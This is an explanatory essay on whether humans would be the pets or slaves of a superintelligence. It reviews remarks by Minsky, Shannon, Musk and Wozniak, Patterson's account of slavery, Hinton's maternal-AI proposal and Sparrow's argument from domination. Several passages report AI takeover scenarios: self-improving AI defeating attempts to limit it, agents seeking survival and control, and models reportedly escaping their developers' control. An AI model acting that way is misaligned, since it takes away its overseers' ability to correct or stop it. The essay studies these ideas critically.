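# Would humans be the pets or slaves of a superintelligence, and would equal intelligence change that?

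## Where the pet and slave comparisons come from

People who imagine living alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves often compare humans in that position to pets or slaves. Computer scientists and entrepreneurs have made the comparison in print since at least 1970, some to warn and some to reassure. Philosophers have since treated it as a problem about freedom and status, asking whether a well-kept human would have anything to complain about, and whether the comparison would still apply if humans and machines were equally intelligent.

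*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that can do about the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a *superintelligence*, a mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom and others think superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. If humans can build an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, that AI may be able to build one slightly more intelligent again, and so on. Because an AI's intelligence probably depends mostly on its software, these rounds could follow one another quickly. Writers on the subject call this process an intelligence explosion.

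*Friendly AI* is AI that is well disposed to humans, though it need not obey them or share all their goals. Sparrow describes the "Friendly AI problem" as ensuring that later generations of AI stay sympathetic to humanity and serve its interests, or at least take account of them. Serving someone's interests, as a butler does, is very different from taking account of them, as a good owner does with a dog.

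### The remarks, from Minsky to the present

The best-known version of the pet comparison comes from Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research. The journalist Darrach (1970) interviewed him for *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, which Life (1970) published in its 20 November issue. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, a forecast that proved badly wrong. Other researchers told Darrach that economic planners and armies would gradually delegate their decisions to such machines. Minsky said that switching off a misbehaving system that defends a country or runs its economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and would leave the Americans at the Russians' mercy. He added that once computers had control, humans might never get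 it back and "would survive at their sufferance". "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

Later writers usually quote that line without what precedes it. Sparrow, for example, presents it as Minsky's reply to a question about humanity's future relationship with computers. In Darrach's article, it ends a passage about dependence, in which machines gain power because people hand it to them. Becoming pets is the good outcome, and it requires luck. The quoted wording may not be exact, since Darrach elsewhere gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

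Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, compared humans to dogs in a 1987 interview for the magazine *Omni*. Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, and that he saw no limit to what machines might do and could visualize a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". A few questions earlier, Liversidge had asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him. Shannon said it did not, and that he was "rooting for machines" and had always been on their side. The version in circulation appears to splice these two answers, so that Shannon looks forward to the day when humans are to robots what dogs are to humans, and then adds that he is rooting for the machines.

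Within days of Shannon's death, Fehlinger (2001) repeated the spliced version, with the order of the answers reversed, in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* printed it as a single quotation on 29 August 2026. The surviving text of the interview is a reprint that differs slightly from what *Omni* published, so the magazine's editors may have joined the two sentences.

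Spliced together, the words sound as if Shannon was cheering for the demotion of his own species. In the interview, he mentions dogs in an answer about friendship, to illustrate a gap in ability. Asked about chess computers, he said he did not know whether machines would replace people. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on a 1989 visit to him, reports that he doubted machines "would take over". TechRadar's headline presents the line as a warning about superintelligent AI, but the article interprets it in terms of companionship, mutual love and loyalty.

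Kevin Warwick, a British researcher in cybernetics, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that a machine takeover was all but inevitable. He reasoned that economic incentives drive automation, that arms races push militaries to give their weapons more autonomy, and that self-modifying machines that drift towards a "will to survive" will be harder to switch off. He concluded that humans would soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot". John Durant, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, replied that existing computers were expressions of human power, and that people used the machines and not the other way round. That was a fair description of the computers of 1997, but Warwick was predicting where the incentives would lead.

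In March 2015 two technology entrepreneurs made the pet comparison within days of each other. StarTalk's *Sunday* (2015) announced on 21 March that Elon Musk would be the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's guest the next day. According to Motherboard's *Elon Musk on superintelligent robots*, Tyson asked whether a superintelligence would domesticate humans, and Musk answered, "We'll be like a pet labrador if we're lucky." Minsky had used almost the same words for the condition "if we're lucky". Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, left out the condition three months later and reported the remark as a warning that robots will use humans as pets. Motherboard's headline writer described the machines as enslaving humans "as pets", as though being a slave and being a pet were the same.

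Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told the *Australian Financial Review* on 23 March that the future was "scary and very bad for people". Quartz's *Steve Wozniak says world domination by robots could be thwarted* reports that he wondered whether humans would be gods, family pets, or ants that get stepped on. The thought of becoming a pet had made him resolve to treat his own dog well. By June he had changed his mind. Snyder reports that he told a technology conference in Austin he "got over" his fear of replacement, because machines that intelligent would know they had to preserve nature, which includes humans. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* gives a different reason, that the machines would realise they needed us. That article and The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* both quote him as saying that people "want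 to be the family pet".

Between March and June, Wozniak changed his view of how the owner would behave, but almost nothing else about the imagined relation. In both versions, humans are the dog and the machines decide. His two grounds for optimism are weak. People who preserve nature also fence and cull it, so a machine's wish to preserve humanity would give any particular human little assurance. Needing humans would not guarantee that machines treat them kindly, since slave owners also needed their slaves.

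A year later, at the 2016 Code Conference in California, Musk described a "benign situation" in which humans would be so far below AI in intelligence that they would resemble a pet or a house cat, according to Trusted Reviews' *Elon Musk's maddest predictions*. He disliked even that prospect, saying, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat." He proposed a "neural lace", a wireless link between brain and computer that would add a digital layer to human intelligence, according to the South China Morning Post (2016). His proposal rests on the assumption that people would be pets because they are less intelligent, and that closing the gap would change this.

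A more recent version compares humans to servants. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book on the generation growing up with AI, Stock (2026) imagines a middling AI deciding what to do with humanity. It chooses to make humans its minions while letting them believe that it serves them. It would have them build power stations, manufacture chips, mine rare earths and install monitors everywhere. Stock's joke is that people are already doing all of this, at great expense and often to the detriment of their family lives.

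The joke shows how loosely people use the word "servant" here. People build data centres for profit, wages or national advantage. Their work also makes AI more capable, but that does not put them under an AI's command. To call them servants in a stronger sense, Stock would need to show that they could not stop, or that something other than people was directing the work.

### Three questions in one comparison

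The speakers disagree about different things. When Minsky and Musk say "if we're lucky", they are talking about whether a superintelligence would keep humans at all. Wozniak in June 2015 and Musk in 2016 both imagine that it would, but they differ over whether people should want to be kept. Shannon's dogs and Musk's neural lace raise the question of whether the comparison depends on a gap in intelligence. Pets and slaves are by definition somebody's inferiors, so neither word would obviously fit if humans and machines had equal status. According to one objection, equal intelligence would be enough to make both words irrelevant.

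The answers are independent of one another. A superintelligence might keep humans or dispose of them regardless of whether they liked the arrangement. People might be content in a position they ought not to accept, and Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be a master. Even if both sides were equally intelligent, one might still have all the power.

### Would a superintelligence keep humans at all?

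Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has worked on the dangers of AI since around 2000, doubts that humans would become pets. He argues that an AI that improves its own software might become superintelligent before anyone could interrupt it, and could then use its intelligence to defeat any attempt to limit it. Sparrow describes the second claim as an article of faith in the literature. Yudkowsky also argues that such a machine could destroy people without being hostile, because human deaths could be a by-product of pursuing goals unrelated to human welfare. Bostrom's example, which Sparrow retells, is an AI built to manufacture paperclips that uses people as raw material. An AI might also come to regard humans as a threat or a nuisance. On this view pets are a remote possibility, since an owner has to care about a pet to keep it, and nobody knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence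 would care about humans.

The opposing argument, drawn from evolutionary biology and game theory, is that powerful agents with conflicting goals seldom exterminate or subjugate each other. Far more often, they trade benefits, avoid each other or coexist because the stronger ignores the weaker. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them for their pollination, and gelada monkeys tolerate Ethiopian wolves near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily among the monkeys. Swimmers and jellyfish avoid each other because fighting is worse for them than moving away, and humans pay no attention to plankton. Greater intelligence would make extermination easier, but it would also make trade and avoidance easier, so on this view there is no reason to expect the proportions to shift. Stock adds that AI would do better in the cold vacuum of space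 than on a wet planet, and so has little reason to compete with humans for the Earth.

This argument usefully shows that a conflict of goals does not lead straight to extinction, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Most of the peaceful pairs in the count never wanted the same thing, and the survival of plankton does not protect the plants and animals of a rainforest that people want to farm. Avoidance is usually worthwhile because the weaker side can hurt the stronger one, and Yudkowsky expects humans to lose that ability. The comparison of how much effort extermination and avoidance take is also inconclusive. If both get easier, the outcome depends on which does so faster, and nobody knows which will.

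Trade is the most promising of the three, but it lasts only as long as humans can offer something a superintelligence cannot easily get elsewhere. Stock himself sketches how that could end. An AI tired of humanity would wait a century while people trained robots to do all human work and came to rely on AI for everything, then switch itself off. He does not believe this will happen, but his scenario shows that being useful now gives humans little protection later.

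Yudkowsky's argument is open to challenge because it assumes that one AI would quickly pull ahead of everyone else and that its goals would conflict with human survival. Slower progress would give people time to correct mistakes, and several AIs of similar power might restrain one another. He argues that friendly AI is hard to build and that failure could be fatal. This is not an objection to friendly AI itself, which would by definition be well disposed to humans.

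Even the hopeful side compares humans to pets. One form of trade it describes is domestication, in which an AI would in effect farm humans for benefits they might deliver later. Its example of an animal that did well from this bargain is the Bengal cat, which no longer has to look for food. Whether people could accept such a bargain, and whether equal intelligence would release them from it, are questions that arise only if humans survive, so the rest of this discussion assumes that they do.

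## What makes someone a pet or a slave

Whether humans who survived the arrival of a superintelligence would be its pets or its slaves depends partly on what the two words mean. Slavery has a legal definition from 1926 and a competing one from historical sociology, and some cases that matter here count as slavery under only one of them. People have argued less about what a pet is, but it is not hard to draw a workable definition from how they keep animals.

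### Slavery as ownership and slavery as social death

The first article of the Slavery Convention of 25 September 1926, printed in the United Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1955), defines slavery as the "status or condition" of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Allain notes in *Slavery Convention* that the definition reappears in a supplementary convention of 1956 and in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. The 1956 convention deals separately with people who are unfree in other ways, such as serfs and people in debt bondage. A serf has to live and work on someone else's land and cannot change his status. A person in debt bondage works for a creditor on terms that may never clear the debt.

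Because of the word "condition", the definition covers people whom nobody legally owns. A superintelligence could therefore hold slaves in this sense without any legal right to them, if it treated people as owners treat their property. But the word "any" makes the definition very wide. Owners decide where to keep their property, and prison governors and parents make similar decisions about people who are not slaves. A judge still has to decide how many of an owner's powers are enough to make someone a slave.

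In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson deliberately left ownership out of his definition of slavery, which was "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". He reached this definition by comparing slaveholding societies across the world, including those in a standard anthropological sample of 186 cultures.

Violence belongs in the definition because masters everywhere relied on it. Patterson knew of no slaveholding society where masters thought they could do without the whip. People typically became slaves when they would otherwise have died as war captives, as criminals or from hunger, and they were spared only as long as they submitted. Minsky's remark that humans "would survive at their sufferance" describes much the same arrangement. A slave depended on the master in this way even if the master was not cruel.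 *The Unfree*, Commentary's review of Patterson's book, explains that a master might mute or disguise his absolute power over a slave but could always use it.

*Natal alienation* is Patterson's term for the loss of every claim that comes with birth. Slaves loved their parents, partners and children, but nobody had to respect those ties, and a master could sell a man away from his wife. Peter Clifton, a former slave from South Carolina, recalled that men always feared this, although he had never known his own master to do it. Dishonour followed, because a slave had no power except through the master and so had no reputation of his own to defend.

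Patterson's strongest argument against defining slaves as property is his comparison of slaves with debtors. In many societies, masters had complete control over their debtors and could even sell them. The servitude usually lasted for life, because the debtor's work paid only the interest. Yet the debtor's children almost never inherited it. Patterson argues that slaves' children did inherit their parents' condition because the parents had no family claims to pass on and nobody but the master had any claim to the children. He treats talk of property as a way of making force sound respectable. Historians have continued to discuss the question, and David Lewis's chapter in *On Human Bondage* (Bodel and Scheidel, 2017) reexamines the place of property in ancient slavery.

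The two definitions would classify some imagined futures differently. Suppose a superintelligence decided where everyone lived and what they did all day, but left families, languages and religions alone. It might well be a slaveholder under the 1926 definition, but Patterson's natal alienation would be missing. Dishonour might be missing too, because free people were the ones who looked down on slaves, and this future would have no free people. Humans would count as dishonoured only if the superintelligence's opinion of them mattered.

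Neither definition requires slaves to work. According to Patterson, masters in many societies did not care what their slaves produced, and in much of the Islamic world slaves produced nothing and lived at their masters' expense. Some masters wanted slaves only for the honour of having them. A superintelligence with plenty of robots might therefore still enslave humans, even if it did not need their labour. But it would need some other reason to keep them, and it would be odd to expect a machine to want honour.

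### What makes an animal a pet

The Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Protection of Pet Animals* (1987) describes a pet as an animal that people keep, particularly at home, for private enjoyment and companionship. That purpose includes affection, or the hope of it, and separates pets from livestock. A typical pet has an owner who can sell it or give it away, and who controls where it goes and whether it breeds. It depends on that owner for food, shelter and medicine. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication in general by control over reproduction. It calls an animal domesticated if people choose its mates, and feral if it escapes and regains its autonomy.

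Much of Patterson's account of slavery fits pets as well. Breeders take puppies from their mothers at about eight weeks, and hardly anyone thinks that mother and puppy have a claim to each other. Masters gave new slaves new names, clothes and hairstyles to mark the change in their lives, and people do the same to dogs. The main difference is that owners are usually fond of their pets and seldom expect them to work. As far as anyone can tell, a dog also does not feel dishonoured, though a human pet probably would.

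Philosophers of animal ethics disagree about whether the fondness makes the arrangement acceptable. Gary Francione, an American law professor, and Anna Charlton argue in *The Case Against Pets* (2016) that it does not. They think animals have a right not to be property, because an owner, even a kind one, can decide how much an animal's interests are worth. They also object to the dependence itself, since people have bred dogs and cats that must rely on humans for everything throughout their lives. They live with rescued dogs and believe that people should look after the pets that already exist, but they would not breed any more, even if every animal were sure of a good home.

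Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka had already argued against this position in *Zoopolis* (2011). They agree that domestication was unjust and that animals should not be property, but they deny that dependence is degrading in itself, since all humans depend on others, some of them heavily and for life. They also argue that a society that brings outsiders in by force owes them membership, just as the right response to American slavery was to make the former slaves citizens, not to let them die out. They see preventing every dog and cat from breeding as a further act of control.

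They propose citizenship for domesticated animals. The animals would have rights to protection, medical care and movement in shared spaces. People who knew the animals well would interpret what they wanted and represent them in politics. Humans could still benefit from the animals, for example by using sheep's wool, as long as they did not exploit them.

Francione's criticism applies to humans better than his remedy, which would require human pets to stop having children. Donaldson and Kymlicka propose citizenship instead, which people might want. But dogs with citizenship would have rights only as long as humans chose to uphold them, because dogs cannot enforce rights themselves. A superintelligence that granted citizenship to humans might be equally free to withdraw it.

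### Other kinds of dependant

Pets and slaves live under someone else's control, but so do zoo animals, children, adults under guardianship, and the subjects of a benevolent ruler.

| | Does anyone own them? | Does anyone use their labour? | Can they leave? | Can they object? | Should the dependence end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | Yes | Seldom | Usually not | Only by behaviour, such as biting or hiding | No |
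| Slave | Yes, in law or in practice | Usually, but not always | No | They can speak, but the master need not listen | Only if the master chooses to free them |
| Zoo animal | Usually | No, though visitors pay to see it | No | Only by behaviour | No, except for animals that a zoo means to release |
| Child | No | Little, and the law limits it | Not until adulthood | Yes, and relatives or a court can step in | Yes |
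| Ward | No | No | Not without the guardian's or a court's agreement | Yes, to a court | Yes, if the ward recovers |
| Subject of a benevolent ruler | No | Sometimes, through taxes or conscription | If the ruler allows it | By petition, which the ruler can ignore | No |

Most people associate slavery with ownership and labour. A person living comfortably under a superintelligence might have no owner and no work, and would then be more like the subject of a benevolent ruler than a slave. If people could not travel where they liked, a zoo animal would be a closer comparison.

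Children and wards are in a better position than the others because someone outside the relationship can intervene. A court can take a child from a bad home or replace a guardian who steals. Their dependence is also supposed to be for their own benefit, and children grow up. The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls exposure to another's unchecked power "domination", and Anca Gheaus has asked how far even good parents dominate their children. Humans under a superintelligence might have no court that could overrule it, and they might never outgrow their dependence on it.

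### A rich slave and a roaming cat

Some real cases fit the definitions awkwardly. Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor Tiberius, lived better than most free Romans. He was a treasury official for the province around Lyon. When he died on a visit to Rome, the sixteen slaves who were with him put up an inscription in his memory. They included a doctor, two cooks and several secretaries.

Musicus was still a slave under both definitions. Roman law let slaves manage money and even other slaves, but everything they managed belonged to the master, who could take it back. Tiberius could have sold Musicus or sent him to a farm. Patterson argues that elite slaves like him were genuine slaves. He quotes an old description of the Janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's slave soldiers, as men the sultan could "raise without Envy and destroy without Danger". Destroying a slave was less dangerous than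 ruining a free nobleman, whose relatives and allies would resent it, because no one was obliged to recognise a slave's family.

Dishonour is the hardest part of Patterson's definition to apply here, since sixteen people thought well enough of Musicus to pay for a monument. Patterson can reply that Musicus's honour came through the emperor and would have vanished with the emperor's favour. That seems right, but it means that dishonour depends on where a slave's standing comes from, so a contented and respected man could have been dishonoured without ever feeling it. A life of luxury under a superintelligence therefore would not by itself show that people had escaped slavery.

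A free-roaming cat fails the tests of movement and breeding. It comes and goes through a flap in the door, hunts, and may eat a second dinner at a neighbour's house. Unless someone has had it neutered, it also chooses its own mates, which is why Human Progress calls house cats only partly domesticated. People still call the cat a pet because it has an owner who feeds it and is fond of it.

A cat can leave its owner for good, and cats do sometimes move in with a neighbour who feeds them better, so an owner who wants to keep one has some reason to treat it well. Musicus had far more wealth and responsibility than any cat, but he would have been a runaway if he had left without permission. Musk's "house cat" may have been a better choice than he intended, because a human with a cat's freedom to leave would be in a much stronger position than one with a labrador's. But a cat's freedom depends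 on its owner letting it out and on there being other homes to go to, and humans would have nowhere else to go if one superintelligence controlled everything.

### Pets that can talk

Unlike dogs, humans can speak. They would also know that a machine was keeping them, could discuss it with one another, and might resent it. This weakens the comparison with pets, but not with slaves, who could speak and understood their position. Understanding such a position can make it worse. In a comedy by the Roman playwright Plautus, which Patterson quotes, the slave Sosia complains not just about the work but about "knowing you're a slave, and nothing can alter it".

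Unlike dogs, humans could still use speech to explain exactly what they wanted, which would spare a well-meaning superintelligence the guesswork that Donaldson and Kymlicka leave to interpreters. They could also plan together, as the slaves of the French colony of Saint-Domingue did in the rebellion that led to Haiti's independence in 1804. How useful speech would be depends on how far ahead the superintelligence was. If it could already predict what people wanted, they would have little to tell it, and if it could read their messages, they would struggle to organise a rebellion.

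Human understanding might also have a limit. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, that machines may come to understand things that human brains cannot, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. People in that situation would know that a machine was making decisions about them but could not follow its reasons. A dog at the vet is in a similar position, except that it probably does not question the vet's decisions.

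### Whether makers have a claim on what they make

Humans would have made the superintelligence, or at least the machines that made it, whereas dogs did not make their owners. The writer known as Singularity Utopia argued in 2015 that this would make humans the parents and the superintelligence their child. If so, calling humans the pets reverses the roles.

Making something might later give the maker a right to command it, a claim to its gratitude, or the means to control it. The maker could have any one of these without the others.

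The idea that makers have a right to command what they make is old in political philosophy. Robert Filmer, a 17th-century royalist, traced the authority of kings to that of fathers, who give their children life. John Locke replied in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that begetting a child gives a father no authority over it. He argued that parents have authority because children need care, so a father loses his authority if he abandons his child, a foster father gains it by taking the child in, and it ends when the child grows up. On this account, humans would have a parent's authority over an AI only while it needed their care.

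A woman whose father has dementia may become his guardian. He is then both her parent and her ward, and being her father does not entitle him to overrule her. Humans could likewise be both the makers of a superintelligence and its pets, because being a pet depends on who is in charge now, not on who made whom.

People have also justified owning something by claiming to have made it. In The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly predicts that many people will treat AI systems as slaves and excuse it by saying the systems are "made not born". He does not expect people and AI to relate as parents and children. Patterson records a saying of the Kel Gress, a Tuareg group in the Sahara: "All persons are created by God, the slave is created by the Tuareg." The Tuareg had not literally created their slaves, but they claimed to have because it made their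 mastery sound complete.

A superintelligence's gratitude would be worth having even if it gave humans no right to command. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, doubts that humans could count on it. Animals care for their offspring because evolution favoured those that did, and he suggests that humans came to care for their parents in societies where old people passed on knowledge and wisdom. There is no reason to expect either habit in an artificial mind. But he thinks a superintelligence might judge humanity partly by how helpful it had been. In his example, humanity scores well for the money and infrastructure it invested in AI, and poorly for the quality of AI's training data and the purposes AI serves. He admits that no empirical evidence supports his list of principles. Even if he is right, a good score might earn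 humans kind treatment but would not give them control.

That leaves practical control, which AI developers currently have. Human Progress compares them to dog breeders because they, along with consumers and regulators, decide which systems survive into the next generation. But this power comes from being able to retrain a system, withhold it or switch it off. A company that bought a model would acquire the same power, while an engineer who built it and then resigned would have none. Hinton, for example, who left Google in 2023, helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, but that gives him no say over what they do.

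Even the companies in charge do not have complete control of their AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic recently published incident reports describing how their most advanced models had occasionally escaped control, according to *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026).

Makers have the first opportunity to shape what a machine is like. Hinton compares developers to parents and AI to their child. HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* reports that, when talking about training data, he asked whether anyone would teach their child to read from the diaries of serial killers. For the time after AI has overtaken people, he reverses the roles, making AI the parent and people the child.

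### The mother and the infant

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, presented the reversed version in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He argued that any smart AI agent would quickly acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, and that trying to keep such agents submissive would fail. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He therefore proposed that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct, saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," as Harrison Dupré reports in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*.

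Harrison Dupré objects that the maternal instinct may not exist. Many new mothers feel no immediate bond with their babies, and research suggests that they often learn to feel it over time. Hinton's proposal does not need the instinct to be real, because developers could try to build a lasting concern for people into AI whatever its source in mothers. But he offers mothers as proof that the arrangement can work. If their care comes from months of contact and the social pressure Hinton mentioned, developers have no ready-made mechanism to copy.

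Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, welcomed the proposal as a simplified version of what he had recommended for years. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he wants developers to build AI that can act only to achieve goals set for it, within guardrails that would work like animal instincts. Some would be simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* quotes him as writing that such systems would pursue only "objectives we give them", and reports that he considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails.

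LeCun and Hinton agree less than LeCun suggests. A mother has empathy for her baby, but she doesn't submit to it or let it set her goals. In a later talk in Toronto, Hinton proposed that technology leaders stop trying to make superintelligent AI a submissive executive assistant to humans, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. Hinton's AI would be in charge, while LeCun's would be a considerate servant. Empathy and submission can also conflict. If someone ordered a machine to do something that would badly hurt them, submission would require it to obey, but empathy might lead it to refuse.

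Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer vision researcher, rejected the comparison at the same conference. She called it "the wrong way to frame it" and argued for AI that "preserves human dignity and agency", according to zhangxinyue (2025). She has a point, since an infant makes almost no decisions about its own life. But her alternative assumes that people will still decide how to use AI. A year later, on stage with Hinton at Ai4, she described AI as "a rapidly evolving tool" and warned against taking away people's agency, Buntz reports. Hinton expects AI to stop being a tool, and if he is right, wanting to keep human agency will not be enough to preserve it.

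Hinton has held to the idea since. At Starmus, according to ABC Color, he told his audience to think of AI systems as "our mothers" rather than "our ridiculous assistants". He also addressed the worry that a superintelligence able to rewrite its own code might delete its concern for people. He argued that a mother may wish she could sleep while her baby is crying, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a reasonable argument about a machine that already cares, but it doesn't explain how to make one care, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have found no reliable way to do that.

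He also overstates the baby's control. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it cannot choose its doctor, decide where the family lives or replace her with someone else. Its crying has an effect because she cares. A pet has the same kind of influence, such as when a cat gets its owner up at five to feed it.

A baby's position is acceptable largely because the baby will grow up. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto described AI that would want humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential". Humans would need such an AI mother for the rest of their lives, however loving she was, and in that respect they would be more like pets than children.

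## Whether a kind superintelligence would still be a master

A superintelligence that cared for people as a mother cares for her baby might treat them very well and still make every important decision for them. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that such people would be slaves, because freedom depends on what a powerful party could do to you, even if it never does. He takes this idea of freedom from Philip Pettit.

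### Pettit's definition of domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit writes that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Philosophers call the theory republican because it revives the Roman idea of a free citizen as the opposite of a slave.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) count force, penalties, threats, and lies about a person's options as interference. Power is arbitrary if its holder can choose freely whether to use it and nothing forces the holder to go by what the people affected think is good for them. Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit has replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". The newer word makes it clearer that even wise and fair interference can dominate people if they have no control over it.

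The theory differs most from its rivals in holding that power over someone reduces their freedom even if nobody uses it. A slave with an easygoing master may spend every day as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit compares him to a horse whose rider has let the reins go slack. The simplest version of negative liberty defines freedom as the absence of actual interference, so it counts the slave as free for as long as his master leaves him alone, while Pettit says he is not free at all. Lovett and Pettit make the same point about wives in 19th-century Britain and America. A kind husband might never use his powers over his wife, but she could do as she liked only while he stayed kind. They accept that she was better off than a cruel man's wife.

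Interference can also leave people free. In one of Pettit's examples, which Simpson retells, someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to return the key that evening, that is interference, but on the drinker's own terms. Pettit similarly thinks that citizens can obey democratic laws without having a master if they have an equal share in controlling their government and would resist it if it stopped listening to them. According to *Freedom and Actual Interference*, he even holds that such laws may promote freedom. But Simpson thinks Pettit's claim that imprisonment need not take away freedom is the best evidence that his theory describes something other than freedom.

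### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies the theory to a friendly superintelligence. His argument has four steps:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted to.
3. People could not stop it or remove it.
4. So it would dominate them, however kindly it behaved, and they would not be free.

Yudkowsky and the other writers he criticises already claim that people could not stop a superintelligence, so they can hardly object when he borrows that claim. But his argument depends on it. If people could reliably switch a superintelligence off, it would not dominate them, and they would have less reason to worry about whether it was friendly.

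Sparrow compares a superintelligence to a government. A government can rule without dominating its citizens if it justifies what it does in terms they accept, and if they can check its power when it fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. People under a superintelligence could argue with it, and it might listen carefully, but they would have no way to check its power if it ignored them.

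One could also deny that a machine could interfere "at will", because it may not have a will. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram have defended government by algorithm partly on this ground. They argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no intentions, and that using them makes decisions depend less on officials' moods and prejudices. But they accept that an algorithm might transmit the will of its creators. They say customers must be able to challenge a loan decision that a bank makes by algorithm.

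This is a reasonable defence of a fixed formula for deciding loans. It is much less convincing for a superintelligence that makes plans, predicts how people will react and changes its plans to suit. Even if such a machine had no will of its own, the company running it would, and that company would be people's master unless they could hold it to account.

### An AI that asks first, and one that cannot want to do harm

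Sparrow considers two designs that might escape his argument. One, which he finds in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is an AI that consults people and then carries out their wishes, as an executive carries out a legislature's decisions. Sparrow agrees that AI can often work this way, as a tool for goals that people have chosen. But he objects that a superintelligence would consult people only as long as it wanted to.

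A king who always chooses to follow his parliament's advice may govern exactly like a king who has to follow it, until king and parliament disagree about something important. Parliament is then in charge only if the king has to obey it. A superintelligence that consults people is like the king who chooses to listen, and making it very polite would not change that.

The other design is an AI that never acts against human interests. Sparrow thinks that if it could harm people but never wanted to, they would still depend on what it wanted. If its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them, he accepts that they might keep their freedom. According to Simpson, Pettit normally requires the check on a powerful party to come from outside, but he will accept an internal one if it works like a phobia and makes the person unable to act. A machine with something like a phobia of overruling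 people might therefore not be a master.

Sparrow doubts that anyone could build it. He also wonders whether something with such limits on what it can want would be an agent, and so whether it would be genuinely intelligent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. That seems right, although a superintelligence might need many more limits than a decent person has.

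A more serious problem is that fixing a machine's motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people. If that idea were slightly wrong, or became wrong as people changed, nobody could correct it. Pettit's theory suggests another limit, because it makes people's freedom depend on whether power has to follow their own judgement of their interests. A machine that could not want to harm people might still impose a diet, a curfew or a religion that it believed would help them. The phobia would have to be of overriding people rather than hurting them, and the machine would then have to let them make bad decisions.

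### Looking a machine in the eye

Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough test of whether people have enough protection. They pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Citizens of a healthy republic can pass, whether rich or poor, because nobody has unchecked power over anyone else. Sparrow argues that humans would fail the test with even a friendly superintelligence. They would have reason to please it, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react. He says that many women and employees will recognise this position.

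If a kind superintelligence never punished anyone for being rude, people might eventually learn to talk to it as frankly as they do to a shop assistant. Sparrow could answer that they would still have reason to be careful, even if they no longer were. But then he learns nothing from the test beyond what he has already assumed, that the machine has power nobody can check.

Lovett and Pettit's understanding of the eyeball test supports this criticism. They compare the test to checking whether a child's spots have gone. If the child had measles, the absence of spots shows that the child has recovered, but it cannot show whether the child had measles in the first place. Similarly, once it is clear that another party has power over someone, the eyeball test measures how well that person is protected, but it cannot establish that the power exists.

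### Sparrow's conclusion about AI research

Sparrow concludes that working on friendly AI is a distraction. He argues that if research might lead to a superintelligence, people "need to think again about the wisdom of researching AI at all", though he says he struggles to form an opinion on how likely this is. He would treat the prospect of becoming an AI's pets as a threat, but allows that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to it, if the benefits were spectacular.

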